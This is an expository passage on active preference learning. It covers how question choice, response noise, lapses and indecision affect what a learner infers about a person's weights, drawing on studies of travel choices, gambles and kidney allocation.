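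Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Participants answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart. At the end, participants in the simulations compared two movements, each optimised for the weights learned from one rule's questions, and on average they preferred the one based on information gain.

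This is good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence that the learned weights describe what the participants valued. Before the questions began, the researchers asked each participant to rank the features, to encourage consistent answers. People who had no settled view of how a car should drive may have formed one while doing so. Participants also had to choose one of the two options, so even when they said they could not tell two movements apart, the learner received a choice and updated its weights.

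### Where the easy questions run out

Even at the start, an easy question is useful only if the candidates disagree about the answer. The learner can find such questions early on because its candidates include very different people. After many replies, the remaining candidates resemble each other, so if one would answer a question confidently, most of the others would give the same answer.

An approximation shows what the learner should ask in this case. For a given question, each remaining candidate implies a slightly different utility difference between the two options. Let m and v be the mean and variance of these differences after multiplying by β, and let p be the chance of choosing the first option when the scaled difference is m.

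1. Near m, the logistic curve has slope p(1 − p). The candidates' predicted probabilities therefore have a variance of about [p(1 − p)]² × v.
2. Information gain is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the entropies. For a curve that bends downwards, this gap is about half the curvature times the variance of the predictions. The entropy curve has curvature 1/(p(1 − p)) at p.
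3. Multiplying these gives

information gain ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × v

This is in natural units; multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits. For the choice between 20 minutes and €3.33, p is ½ and v is 0.2² = 0.04, so the formula gives 0.007 bits, as before. For five hours against €50 it gives 1.6 bits, which is impossible because a reply with two possible values can carry at most 1 bit. The approximation fails there because the candidates are too far apart.

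The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the learner's best guess is a tie. The variance v is largest when the options differ greatly in features whose weights are still uncertain. The best late questions therefore compare options that differ greatly in these features but that the learner estimates to be nearly equal in overall value.

Suppose the learner has narrowed the weight on time to 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the weight on money makes up the rest of 1. An hour is then worth about €21.25. With β = 1, three offers compare as follows:

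| Offer | Chance of accepting | Wavering (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 12 minutes for €4.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00003 |
| Save 8 hours for €20 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| Save 8 hours for €170 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The second offer is easy to answer, but the third yields more than a hundred times as much information. The third is also about as hard as a question can be under the model, since every plausible candidate would accept with probability close to one half. The reply is informative because that probability differs slightly between candidates. One who values time a little more than average would accept with probability 0.62, and one who values it a little less would accept with probability 0.38.

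Eight hours and €170 both matter to most travellers, so a person may feel conflict here, with strong reasons on each side. The 12-minute offer has the same predicted odds but would leave most people indifferent. A learner that maximises information gain will favour the painful near-tie over the trivial one. The model treats the painful near-tie as an ordinary question with a noisy reply. The calculation assumes that a torn person's choice still leans towards the option with the higher utility, but it cannot test that assumption.

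The designer could try to avoid this problem by raising the stakes. An offer to save 80 hours for €1,700 multiplies every utility difference by ten, and the Bradley-Terry model would again predict confident answers for most candidates. But real trips limit how far the stakes can be raised, and larger sums probably don't help people distinguish €21.25 an hour from €21.50.

*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) proposes a related selection rule. It represents a person's taste as a point on a map of items and assumes that people prefer the item closer to their point. The rule favors pairs that have predicted odds near 50/50 and divide the map across the direction in which the person's position is most uncertain. The late-stage formula combines the same two criteria. The paper also proves a lower bound on the information gained from an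 evenly split question. The bound rises with this uncertainty and with the reliability of the reply.

In simulations with a map of 10,000 foods, the rule did about as well as maximising information gain directly. So did a variant that takes less computation and only requires the dividing line to pass through the learner's current estimate. Both beat random questions, which beat two older methods. One of those older methods tried to remove noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer.

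### How quickly the error shrinks

Learning must slow down if the best late questions get nearly random answers. In *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak worked out how much it slows in a search for one threshold, such as the highest price a traveller would pay to save an hour. In the case they consider most relevant in practice, the answers become noisier as the questions approach the threshold, where each answer is a fair coin toss.

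The speed depends on how the chance of a "yes" changes near the threshold. In the flipping channel it jumps, say from 0.9 just below the threshold to 0.1 just above it, and the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, almost as it would without noise. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a "yes" slopes through one half. *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (Castro and Nowak) shows that for curves that cross one half in a straight line, the excess risk can fall no faster than 1/n after n questions. The excess risk is how much more often the learned threshold mispredicts replies than the true threshold would. It grows with the square of the error in the threshold, so the error falls as 1/√n. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2015) gives this rate for the threshold directly. Ignoring logarithmic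 factors, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The late-stage formula leads to the same law. At a tie, p(1 − p) is ¼, so each reply lowers the entropy of the posterior by about v/8 in natural units. A bell-shaped posterior has entropy ½ ln v plus a constant, so when the entropy falls by v/8, 1/v rises by about ¼. After n replies, v is therefore about 4/n and the standard deviation is about 2/√n. As v shrinks, the estimate improves, but each new reply provides less information.

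For a fairly consistent traveller with β = 10 who values an hour at €21.50, the standard error in euros is about 6.3/√n. This traveller would accept a price of €2 about 998 times in 1,000 and €21 about 54 times in 100. The table compares the number of questions needed with the number for a flipping channel, where the learner starts with a range of €64 and has to find the right interval of the stated width with 95% reliability.

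| Precision | Flipping channel, p = 0.1 | Bradley-Terry, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 25 | 40 |
| €0.10 | 32 | 4,000 |
| €0.01 | 38 | 400,000 |

The kind of noise the person produces hardly matters at a precision of €1, but at ten cents it determines whether the task is possible. A learner that assumes constant noise when the real noise grows near the threshold will also be badly overconfident, because it will treat 32 replies as enough.

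Choosing questions actively still helps under sloping noise. When questions are spread evenly over the range, the best excess risk Castro and Nowak could guarantee falls only as n^(−2/3). They assume very little about the shape of the curve away from the threshold. A learner that assumes the curve is logistic can also use replies to prices far from the threshold, so it gets the square-root law even from a fixed questionnaire. Active choice then improves only the constant, and the learner's accuracy depends more heavily on the curve being right.

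Castro and Nowak also found that the advantage of active learning disappears as the curve becomes flatter around one half. An undecided traveller may produce such a curve. If the traveller would answer at random for any price between €15 and €28, there is no single threshold to find, and further questions inside that range only confirm that the odds are even. The method Castro and Nowak analysed requires the shape of the noise near the threshold to be known beforehand. Ramdas and Singh proposed an alternative that works without this information. It searches in rounds, each over half the previous range, and reaches nearly the best possible rate whatever the shape of the noise, though it still assumes that the threshold exists.

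Less has been proved when there are many features. Canal and colleagues show that the number of questions their rule needs has two parts. One grows with the logarithm of the desired precision, and no method can avoid it. The other grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε measures the remaining variance, and it disappears when replies are perfectly reliable. The second part is what a square-root law would produce. They suspect that noise also forces other methods to ask more questions, but their lower limit does not include these extra questions.

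In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated 30 assistive-robot users whose preferences depended on eight measured outcomes, which might include physical effort. The goal was to predict at least 90% of preferences correctly on test pairs, many of which had nearly equal utilities. This took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with questions chosen to maximise information gain, and 413 with their own method. Their method looks one step ahead and picks the trial that should most reduce uncertainty across a whole region of near-ties. At two minutes a question, 413 comparisons would take a person almost 14 hours. When the test left out pairs with small utility gaps, about 50 questions were enough.

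Most of the questions therefore went to near-ties. Park and Collins required the options in each test pair to differ noticeably in at least one outcome, so many of these near-ties were presumably trade-offs that almost cancelled. If the model is right, a wrong prediction about such a pair does the person little harm, so the hundreds of extra questions are hard to justify.

Information gain also did worse than random questions both on the easiest test pairs and with the largest number of outcomes. Park and Collins suggest that with many outcomes, it can select questions about regions where the candidates disagree only because the learner has almost no data there. Such questions reduce uncertainty about the weights without improving the predictions that matter. Their robot also could not produce a chosen outcome exactly, so it could not offer some informative comparisons. All of these results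 come from simulated users with fixed preferences.

### Options that are too different

The advice so far has been to make the options differ as much as possible while keeping them balanced, but this rests on an assumption about noise that may be wrong. Canal and colleagues consider three versions of the noise. In the first, reliability depends only on the utility difference, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the second, it depends only on how far the person's favourite point is from the line that divides the two options, not on how far apart the options are, so "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" is exactly as reliable a question as "3 or 7?". The third adds a penalty to reliability that grows as the options move apart.

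The simulations could not show which version fits people. Canal and colleagues set the noise level using 958,479 human judgements of which of two foods was more similar to a third. These judgements do not show how reliably people choose between two foods to eat.

In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) build a response model in which people answer unreliably when two options are either nearly identical or very dissimilar. They argue that options can be so far apart that people have no common basis for comparing them. In their model, a person perceives the squared distance between each option and their ideal with an error proportional to that distance. For example, someone who wants a robot to move at 5.5 m/s can judge quite precisely how bad 5 m/s would be, but only vaguely how bad 0 or 10 m/s would be.

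For that person, with the error set at half the squared distance, the chance of choosing the closer speed is 0.73 for 4.9 against 5.1 m/s, 0.88 for 4.5 against 5.5, and 0.63 for 0 against 10. For the same pairs, a Bradley-Terry model with utility equal to minus the squared distance gives 0.55, 0.73 and more than 0.99. The predictions differ most for the extreme pair, 0 against 10.

Their method, Info-Synth, therefore constructs pairs a moderate distance apart. It centres each pair on the learner's current estimate, places the two options along the most uncertain direction, then searches for the best distance between them. It located simulated users more accurately than an earlier method, and the difference was clear when the noise was high, but the earlier method was designed for a different noise model. On text summaries with preferences recorded from a real person, a version restricted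 to existing pairs predicted choices about as well as an exhaustive search and selected its questions much faster.

These results support the search procedure more than the assumptions about how people choose. The simulated users followed the response model, and the summary experiment did not test whether people become less reliable as options move apart. If they do, the large balanced trade-offs from the late-stage formula are worse questions than they would be under the Bradley-Terry model. A learner that asks them will treat an unreliable choice between distant options as strong evidence.

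### Telling people what to look at

Another way to make questions easier is to keep the options the same and change what the person attends to. In the coffee-carrying experiments of Merker and colleagues, the robot could introduce a comparison by asking the participant to focus on the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the person. The learner then interpreted the reply using a separate choice consistency, β, for each feature. It set β to zero for the features the participant was not asked to consider, as if they had played no part in the choice.

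In simulations without these explanations, Merker and colleagues' prior improved the learned weights' reward by an average of 13.0% over standard active learning after five questions. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen task. When the earlier demonstrations had neglected one feature, adding explanations improved performance at first, but performance later declined. The replies showed how the person felt about the named feature but not how to balance it against the others.

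Twelve people then tried the system with and without the prior and the explanations. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned weights significantly, and together they improved them by more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions with explanations easier and less demanding, but they did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their overall rankings showed no clear preference for explanations. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

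The researchers told participants what the robot should achieve and showed them movements that achieved it well, so the study measured how accurately people could pass on an assigned goal. When the goal is the person's own, an instruction to consider only one feature may remove the difficulty that the learner needs information about. For example, a traveller asked to compare a train with a slower bus on time alone will choose the train at once, without deciding how much the saved time is worth.

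## What it means to be undecided

When a traveller is undecided between the train and the bus, how much the learner can infer from their choice depends on why they were undecided. Sometimes the traveller has a preference that a better question would reveal. If they have not formed one yet, a learner that assigns the two options different utilities is representing a preference that does not exist.

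### Reasons for not choosing

Indifference is the simplest case of being undecided. If two trains run the same route at the same price, one at 9:00 and one at 9:05, a traveller who has all morning will be happy with either.

Conflict feels quite different from this. Faced with the offer to save eight hours for €170, the traveller badly needs both the sleep and the money, and cannot decide between them. An evening's thought might or might not produce a firm preference.

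Some philosophers hold that more thought cannot always resolve indecision, because the difficulty lies in the options. Suppose the traveller could spend the summer walking in the Alps or learning the cello. If the two are incomparable, neither is better, nor are they equally good. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang defends a different view, that such options can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Both views are awkward for preference learning, because a single utility per option can only represent one option as better than the other or the two as equal.

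People may also not know their own view yet. Someone who has never slept on a night train cannot say how much the noise would bother them, and one trip would tell them. Others have a view and are unwilling to take responsibility for it. A person asked which of two patients should receive a kidney may think that the younger one should, and still not want to be the one who turns the other away. And some people are saving effort. Comparing two luggage tariffs might take ten minutes and save €2, so the traveller shrugs, although their weights would settle the matter if they did the sums. (Someone who presses a button without reading the question has not considered the options at all, which is a separate problem.)

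A learner is right to assume a hidden preference in the luggage case, and probably with the reluctant judge. That assumption would be premature for the night train and may be false for the Alps and the cello.

### Making one option slightly better

Philosophers have a test that is meant to separate equality from the harder cases. The traveller cannot choose between the train and the bus, and the railway then takes €1 off the fare. The traveller certainly prefers the cheaper train to the dearer one. Write ≻ for "better than" and ~ for "equally good". Then

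cheaper train ≻ train, and train ~ bus, so cheaper train ≻ bus

If the train and the bus were equally good, a €1 improvement to one of them should make the traveller prefer it. If the traveller still cannot choose, the two options were not equally good. It seems that neither was better either, because the traveller would have preferred the better one from the start. This is the small-improvement argument, and its usual conclusion is that the options are incomparable or on a par.

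*The small improvement argument* (2008) objects to this conclusion because "better than" may be vague, as "tall" is. If it is indeterminate whether the train is better than the bus, it can remain indeterminate after a €1 discount. A simpler objection is that a person may have exact utilities but be unable to feel small differences between them.

Two imaginary travellers show how hard this is to rule out. Both face the original choice, in which the train is two hours faster and the bus is €20 cheaper. Ana values an hour at a range from €8 to €14 rather than a single figure, and she prefers an option only if it is better at every value in the range. Ben values an hour at exactly €11 but cannot notice an overall difference smaller than €6. The table gives the train's advantage in euros.

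| Offer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours or €20 | −4 to 8, undecided | 2, undecided |
| The same, train €1 cheaper | −3 to 9, undecided | 3, undecided |
| The same, train €5 cheaper | 1 to 13, train | 7, train |
| 4 hours or €40 | −8 to 16, undecided | 4, undecided |
| The same, train €5 cheaper | −3 to 21, undecided | 9, train |

On the two-hour trip, Ana and Ben respond to every discount in the same way. Both start to prefer the train once it is more than €4 cheaper, and the bus once it is more than €8 cheaper. Doubling the stakes makes their choices differ, because Ana's range doubles while Ben's blur stays the same. But if Ben's blur also grew with the stakes, as in the response model of Nadagouda and colleagues, the two would again behave identically.

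People who are undecided because they don't want responsibility for the choice also stay undecided after a small improvement. Someone who refuses to choose between two patients is unlikely to change their mind because one of them drinks a glass less each week. So the test is good evidence against exact indifference, but it does little to show which alternative is correct. Messerli and Reuter studied hard comparisons empirically and concluded that rough equality or parity explained their results better than incomparability did.

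### Looking for incomplete preferences in behaviour

Economists call Ana's preferences incomplete, meaning that for some pairs she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. A common way to write this replaces the single set of weights with a collection W:

x ≻ y if u(x) > u(y) for every set of weights in W

If the sets of weights rank the options differently, the person has no preference between them. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, instead represent each option with an upper and a lower utility.

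Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that a pattern of choices can reveal incomplete preferences. Many economists had thought this impossible, since a person who picks something appears to prefer it. If a person is indifferent between two options, those options are interchangeable in her other choices. Suppose Ana would be content to take either the train or the bus, and the railway then adds a cheaper but otherwise identical train. She will never take the original train again, but she may still take the bus. If she were indifferent between the original train and the bus, she would stop taking both. Standard theory rules out Ana's pattern. Because she was willing to choose the original train over the bus, it requires her to remain willing to choose that train whenever both are available and she is willing to choose the bus. Eliaz and Ok build a theory of choice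 on a weaker version of this rule.

To apply the idea, we need to know everything a person would be content to choose, which we can't learn from a single choice. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people pick several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most of them came close to maximising a utility and had at least one genuine indifference, typically more than three. Other experimenters have let people avoid choosing.

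Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had people choose between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with €15 for drawing the right colour. The mixture was unknown in one urn and known in the other, where it changed by five balls from one question to the next, through 21 questions. A third button was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns" and left the choice to a fair random device. Each five-ball step slightly improves the known urn, so anyone with one definite estimate for the unknown urn should press that button at most once. Among the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48% pressed it more than once. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only 10% pressed it more than once. A general blur like Ben's is therefore an unlikely explanation, though an unknown urn may be harder to judge than a sum of money.

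It also means that people sometimes pressed a button labelled "indifferent" when they were not indifferent. A learner that offers the reply "about equal" should not treat that reply as proof that the person values the two options about equally.

Some of these people may have wanted the random device as a hedge between known and unknown odds. In the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added an experiment to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. Of the participants whose choices had broken the standard pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third behaved as a taste for randomising predicts, and the rest fitted both explanations.

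Many people like to randomise their choices. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants the same questions about lotteries several times. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90% of participants changed at least one answer. When the same question came three times in a row, and participants knew it would, 71% still did. Forgetting cannot explain the changes between consecutive repetitions, and changing tastes are an unlikely cause unless they change within seconds. Most of those who varied their answers said afterwards that they did so deliberately, typically to hedge. When offered a coin flip for a small fee, 29% paid at least once, which an indifferent person has no reason to do.

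When people varied their answers, it was nearly always on questions where neither option was clearly better, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. But differences in expected utility were a poor predictor of which of these questions people would vary on. Varied answers are a problem for a learner because they look like independent noise around a weak preference, even though the person may have planned them as a set.

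The region where choices are hard can be wide. In *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), people could randomise between a fixed sum and a lottery paying $20 or nothing at even odds. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), an overview of the field, reports that on average they wanted to randomise for every sum from $5.30 to $12. An improvement of a few cents would hardly matter to someone with a range that wide.

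The price of randomising affects what we can infer from it. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) let participants randomise for free and charged them a small fee to choose for themselves. A majority knowingly randomised, but people who were indifferent or wanted to save effort might have done the same.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked participants to compare pairs of monetary gambles. Participants could answer that they ranked the two exactly the same, or that they did not know how they ranked them. The researchers trained an algorithm on the answers, excluding the "don't know" ones, and it later picked a gamble on the participant's behalf. This gave participants a reason to withhold answers they did not trust, without using random devices. Of 639 participants, 39% said "don't know" at least once, though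 in only about 3% of all comparisons.

Participants seem to have used "the same" and "don't know" as intended. When a gamble appeared beside an exact copy of itself, 93% said "the same" and fewer than 1% said "don't know". When the experimenters hid some of the amounts in a new group's gambles, "don't know" rose to 36% for one pair, and to about half for pairs written as complicated formulas (where some people may have declined to do the algebra). "The same" was more common for gambles with similar payoffs, and "don't know" for gambles further apart. This pattern is equally consistent with a range of weights like Ana's and with a blur that grows with distance.

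Nielsen and Rigotti also examined what undecided people were unsure about. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and about half of the participants were unsure of the odds. Telling new participants the exact odds barely changed the share who ever said "don't know", which was 37%. Most of the uncertainty was apparently about how much risk they wanted to take, which more facts would not have resolved.

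### Five models of an undecided answer

Money gambles don't involve the moral reluctance that a kidney question can produce. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues studied the kidney case and turned several explanations of indecision into formulas that a learner can fit. Each formula keeps the ordinary utility u and adds a threshold λ. The last column applies each formula to the time-minded traveller, for whom the train has utility 2.6 and the bus 1.4, with λ = 1.

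| Model | Undecided when | In words | Train or bus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | \|u(x) − u(y)\| ≤ λ | The options are too close | Train |
| Max-δ | \|u(x) − u(y)\| ≥ λ | The options are too far apart | Undecided |
| Min-U | max(u(x), u(y)) ≤ λ | Neither option is good enough | Train |
| Max-U | min(u(x), u(y)) ≥ λ | Both options are good | Undecided |
| Dom | max(M(x, y), M(y, x)) ≤ λ | Neither option wins on every feature | Undecided |

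In the last row, M(x, y) is x's smallest advantage over y on any single feature. The train is ahead by 1.6 on time and behind by 0.4 on money, so M(train, bus) = −0.4 and M(bus, train) = −1.6. Neither value reaches the threshold.

The same utilities thus produce a choice under two of the models and indecision under the other three. A learner that treats every undecided answer as a near-tie implicitly assumes Min-δ. Under Max-U, the same answer would mean that both options are good, whether or not their utilities are close.

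To allow for noise, McElfresh and colleagues give each of the three answers a score. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. In Min-δ, the scores are u(x) − u(y) for x, u(y) − u(x) for y and λ for indecision. The traveller would then choose the train 52% of the time, the bus 5% and neither 43%.

The five models capture only some of the ways a person can be undecided. Min-δ describes indifference with a margin, and Dom describes one strict form of conflict. McElfresh and colleagues link Min-δ to Chang's parity, but options on a par need not be nearly equal. None of the models represents a person who has not formed a view, and they reflect responsibility and effort only if these happen to follow the utilities. All five also assume that every option has a utility, so a good fit cannot show that these utilities exist.

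### What the undecided did when they had to choose

In their first study, McElfresh and colleagues asked two groups to make the same 15 choices between two kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient, while the other, of 62, could also answer "flip a coin". On each question, the same patient got more votes in both groups. The group of 60 cast 751 votes for these more popular patients and 149 for the others. The group of 62 cast 581 votes for the more popular patients and 74 for the others, and chose the coin 275 times.

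There are two obvious ways to handle the coin answers, and neither reproduces the forced result:

| | Majority votes | Minority votes | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Dropping the undecided answers assumes that undecided people would have voted like everyone else, while splitting them assumes that they would have chosen at random. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions at the 1% level. Their test treats all the votes as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 1% level implies.

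Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the numbers also show how undecided people would have chosen if forced to. The second group gave 930 answers, and at the forced rate of 83.4%, about 776 of them would have gone to majority patients. Decided people gave 581 of those, so the other 195 would have come from the 275 coin answers, or 71% of them.

So undecided people leaned towards the majority patient, but less than decided people did. Each of them may have had a mild preference. But the figure would be the same if 42% of the coin answers came from people who were sure about the majority patient but did not want to say so, and the other 58% from people who would have picked at random (0.42 + 0.58 × ½ = 0.71). A learner should treat those two groups very differently.

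Questions also differ widely around this average. On the tenth question, 35 of the 62 people chose the coin, yet 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the majority patient. The same calculation implies that about 97% of the undecided would have picked that patient too. On the first question the figure is about 32%, which implies that most of the undecided would have picked the minority patient. The groups are small, so the figures for individual questions are rough, but they suggest that a single correction for all undecided answers would be unwise.

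McElfresh and colleagues propose a general account of forced answers. In their account, a person who would rather not decide draws again from their own decided answers with probability q, and otherwise picks at random. Setting q = 1 matches dropping the undecided answers, and q = 0 matches splitting them. The totals from the first study correspond to a q of about 0.54.

In the second study, McElfresh and colleagues tested which of the five models described individual people. Each participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients; 132 people had the option of using the coin and 132 did not. The researchers excluded the 26 who had the coin but never used it. They fitted each model to half of each remaining person's answers and tested it on the other half, comparing it with a standard logistic model, random guessing and a small neural network.

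No single model predicted best for everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin, the neural network was best for 30, Min-δ for 29, Max-U for 22, Max-δ for 11 and Min-U for 8. Among those who had to choose, the neural network was best for 61, Max-δ for 31, Min-δ for 26 and Max-U for only one, though the neural network overfitted badly for others. Dom was never the best model for anyone who used the coin. In randomly generated pairs, one patient is at least as good as the other on all three features only about 40% of the time, so with a threshold near zero Dom predicts a coin flip on most questions. Its poor result is therefore evidence against a strict version of conflict more than against conflict itself.

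These results do not justify sorting people into types. For the median participant who could choose the coin, Max-U gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 0.44, Min-δ 0.43 and the logistic model 0.41, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three answers. Twenty answers cannot reliably separate models that close. The estimated weights were similar whichever model fitted best, favouring younger patients, lighter drinkers and people with more dependents, so the remaining uncertainty was mainly about what choosing the coin meant.

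### What a coin flip expresses

"Flip a coin" is a proposal for how to allocate the kidney, so a participant can support it without being undecided. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who had to choose a patient overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who were also allowed to flip a coin did so. They could see the difference and, when pressed, knew which patient they would favour. A natural reading is that they thought one drink a week too trivial to decide who lives, and a lottery fairer.

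A learner that assumes Min-δ would conclude from the coin answer that the participant barely cares about a difference of one drink. On the fairness reading, the participant objects to using that difference to decide who gets the kidney. A system that learned a small weight on drinking from such answers would still give the kidney to the lighter drinker every time, which these participants declined to do.

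Other experiments support this suspicion. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview describes a study in which about a third of participants randomised between €7.50 for themselves and €5 each for themselves and another person. Only 6% randomised when both options were goods for themselves. In another study, participants could press a button labelled "I am not sure what to choose", which also led to a random draw, and they did so less than 10% of the time. Choosing a coin flip is evidently different from admitting uncertainty, although the tasks differed too much to isolate the effect of the wording.

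The kidney studies cannot separate them, because participants could express indecision only by choosing to flip a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but only on language models, which seldom chose any of them. Offering people these replies, along with one saying that chance should decide, would be a simple way to find out what the 275 coin answers meant.

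### Deciding without a single utility

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that if some of those people really had no preference, a learner need not look for the utilities that describe them best. In their view, people hold several values that may have no common measure, and a single utility function hides this by trading them all off at fixed rates. They also argue that rationality does not require a person to have such a function.

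The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that they invite exploitation. Ana holds a ticket for the cheaper train. She has no preference between it and the bus, so she agrees to swap. She has no preference between the bus and the more expensive train either, so she swaps again, and is now €1 worse off with nothing gained. But she can protect herself by refusing any swap that leaves her with something worse than a ticket she has already given up. To do this, she has to remember which tickets she has held, but she doesn't need to put an exact value on an hour. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) likewise conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that small-improvement cases need not make rational choice impossible.

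A more practical reply is that somebody has to decide. The kidney must go to one of the patients, and a system that books Ana's travel has to book something. If it handles many trips consistently, its bookings will imply a value for her time, say €11 an hour. The need to decide is a good reason for the system to have a rule, but it isn't evidence that Ana values an hour at €11. The figure came from the rule, and €9 or €13 would have respected her preferences just as well.

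If the system has stored only the figure of €11, it will turn down an offer at €12 an hour and report that Ana would not want it. Storing the range from €8 to €14 lets it classify the offer as one on which she has no settled view, and either ask her or book whichever trip is easier to cancel.

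## Random answers and what they do to the estimate

The time-minded traveller values an hour at €40. A booking site offers a choice between saving ten hours and saving €100, and the traveller takes the €100. Calling this answer random could mean several different things.

Wavering, the kind of randomness that the Bradley-Terry model describes, almost disappears when one option is far better, so it is an unlikely explanation here. A lapse is an answer unrelated to the options, such as pressing the wrong button when the phone rings. Lapses are as common on easy questions as on hard ones. The traveller's preferences may also have changed since last month's session, perhaps after a pay cut, in which case the answer contradicts the ones given then but fits the others given today.

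Wavering suggests that the utilities are close, while a lapse is no evidence about them. An answer given after the traveller's preference has changed is good evidence of what they want now but poor evidence of what they wanted before.

### A model with lapses

The usual way to allow for lapses is to mix the Bradley-Terry model with a coin toss:

P(choose x over y) = (1 − λ) × 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))) + λ/2

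Here λ is the lapse rate, the share of questions that the person answers at random. In the indecision models, the same letter stood for the threshold. Even on the easiest question, the person is wrong with probability λ/2. As β grows, wavering disappears and the model becomes the flipping channel with p = λ/2.

A low β also produces more mistakes, but it distributes them differently. The table gives the chance of choosing the worse option:

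| Utility difference | β = 1, no lapses | β = 0.8, no lapses | β = 1, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 1 | 27% | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 10% |

On close questions, a person with β = 0.8 is almost indistinguishable from one who lapses on a fifth of the questions. If the lapse model is right, reaching 20 to 1 evidence in its favour takes nearly 50,000 questions on average when the utility difference is 1, but only about 18 when it is 6.

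This is awkward for active learning, because a learner that chooses questions for information about the weights asks mostly near-ties once its estimate is good. It also has to identify easy questions before it has learned the weights. Some questions are easy for almost anyone, such as a choice between two trips where one is both faster and cheaper, and survey designers use them as attention checks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and included two checks per session in which one patient's expected gain in life was negative. They discarded any session with a failed check. This catches people who ignore the task, but someone with λ = 0.2 would still pass both checks 81% of the time.

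### What one slip costs

Suppose again that the learner considers only the time-minded and the thrifty traveller, gives them equal probability, and uses β = 1. For the choice between ten hours and €100, the scaled utility difference (the utility difference multiplied by β) is 6 in favour of the hours for the time-minded traveller and 6 in favour of the money for the thrifty one. Suppose the actual traveller is time-minded but takes the money by mistake.

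Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a thrifty traveller would take the money with probability 0.9975 and a time-minded one with probability 0.0025. The answer is therefore about 400 times as likely to come from a thrifty traveller, and it lowers the probability of the true candidate, the time-minded one, from 50% to 0.25%. Returning it to 50% would take five correct answers to the original train-or-bus question.

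If the learner allows for a lapse rate of λ = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.898 and 0.102. The same mistake now counts about 9 to 1 against the time-minded candidate, which keeps a probability of 10%. Three correct train-or-bus answers more than offset the mistake. At this lapse rate, no single answer can count more than 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1, however easy the question.

This caution does little harm if the traveller never answers at random. Two correct answers to the ten-hour question give odds of 78 to 1 in favour of the truth, while the plain model would give about 160,000 to 1, but few decisions depend on that difference.

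Active learning can make the mistake worse. After the mistaken answer, the plain learner has only 0.025 bits of uncertainty left about time and money, so the expected information from another question about them can't exceed that. If its rule is to stop at 99% confidence, it asks nothing more. If it is also uncertain how much the traveller cares about comfort, it asks about comfort instead. If questions were chosen at random, some would by chance be about time and money again.

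A learner that allows for lapses still has 0.475 bits of uncertainty, so active learning helps it correct the mistake. A similar ten-hour question has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits, compared with 0.02 for the plain learner, so the learner soon checks the surprising answer. One correct reply restores even odds, and a second raises the probability of the time-minded candidate to 90%.

In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2019) describe DOSE (dynamically optimized sequential experimentation), a Bayesian method that measures attitudes to risk by choosing the most informative questions about money gambles. They point out that DOSE, unlike plain halving, can recover from an early mistake, and that under halving such mistakes do the most damage to the estimates for people with extreme preferences.

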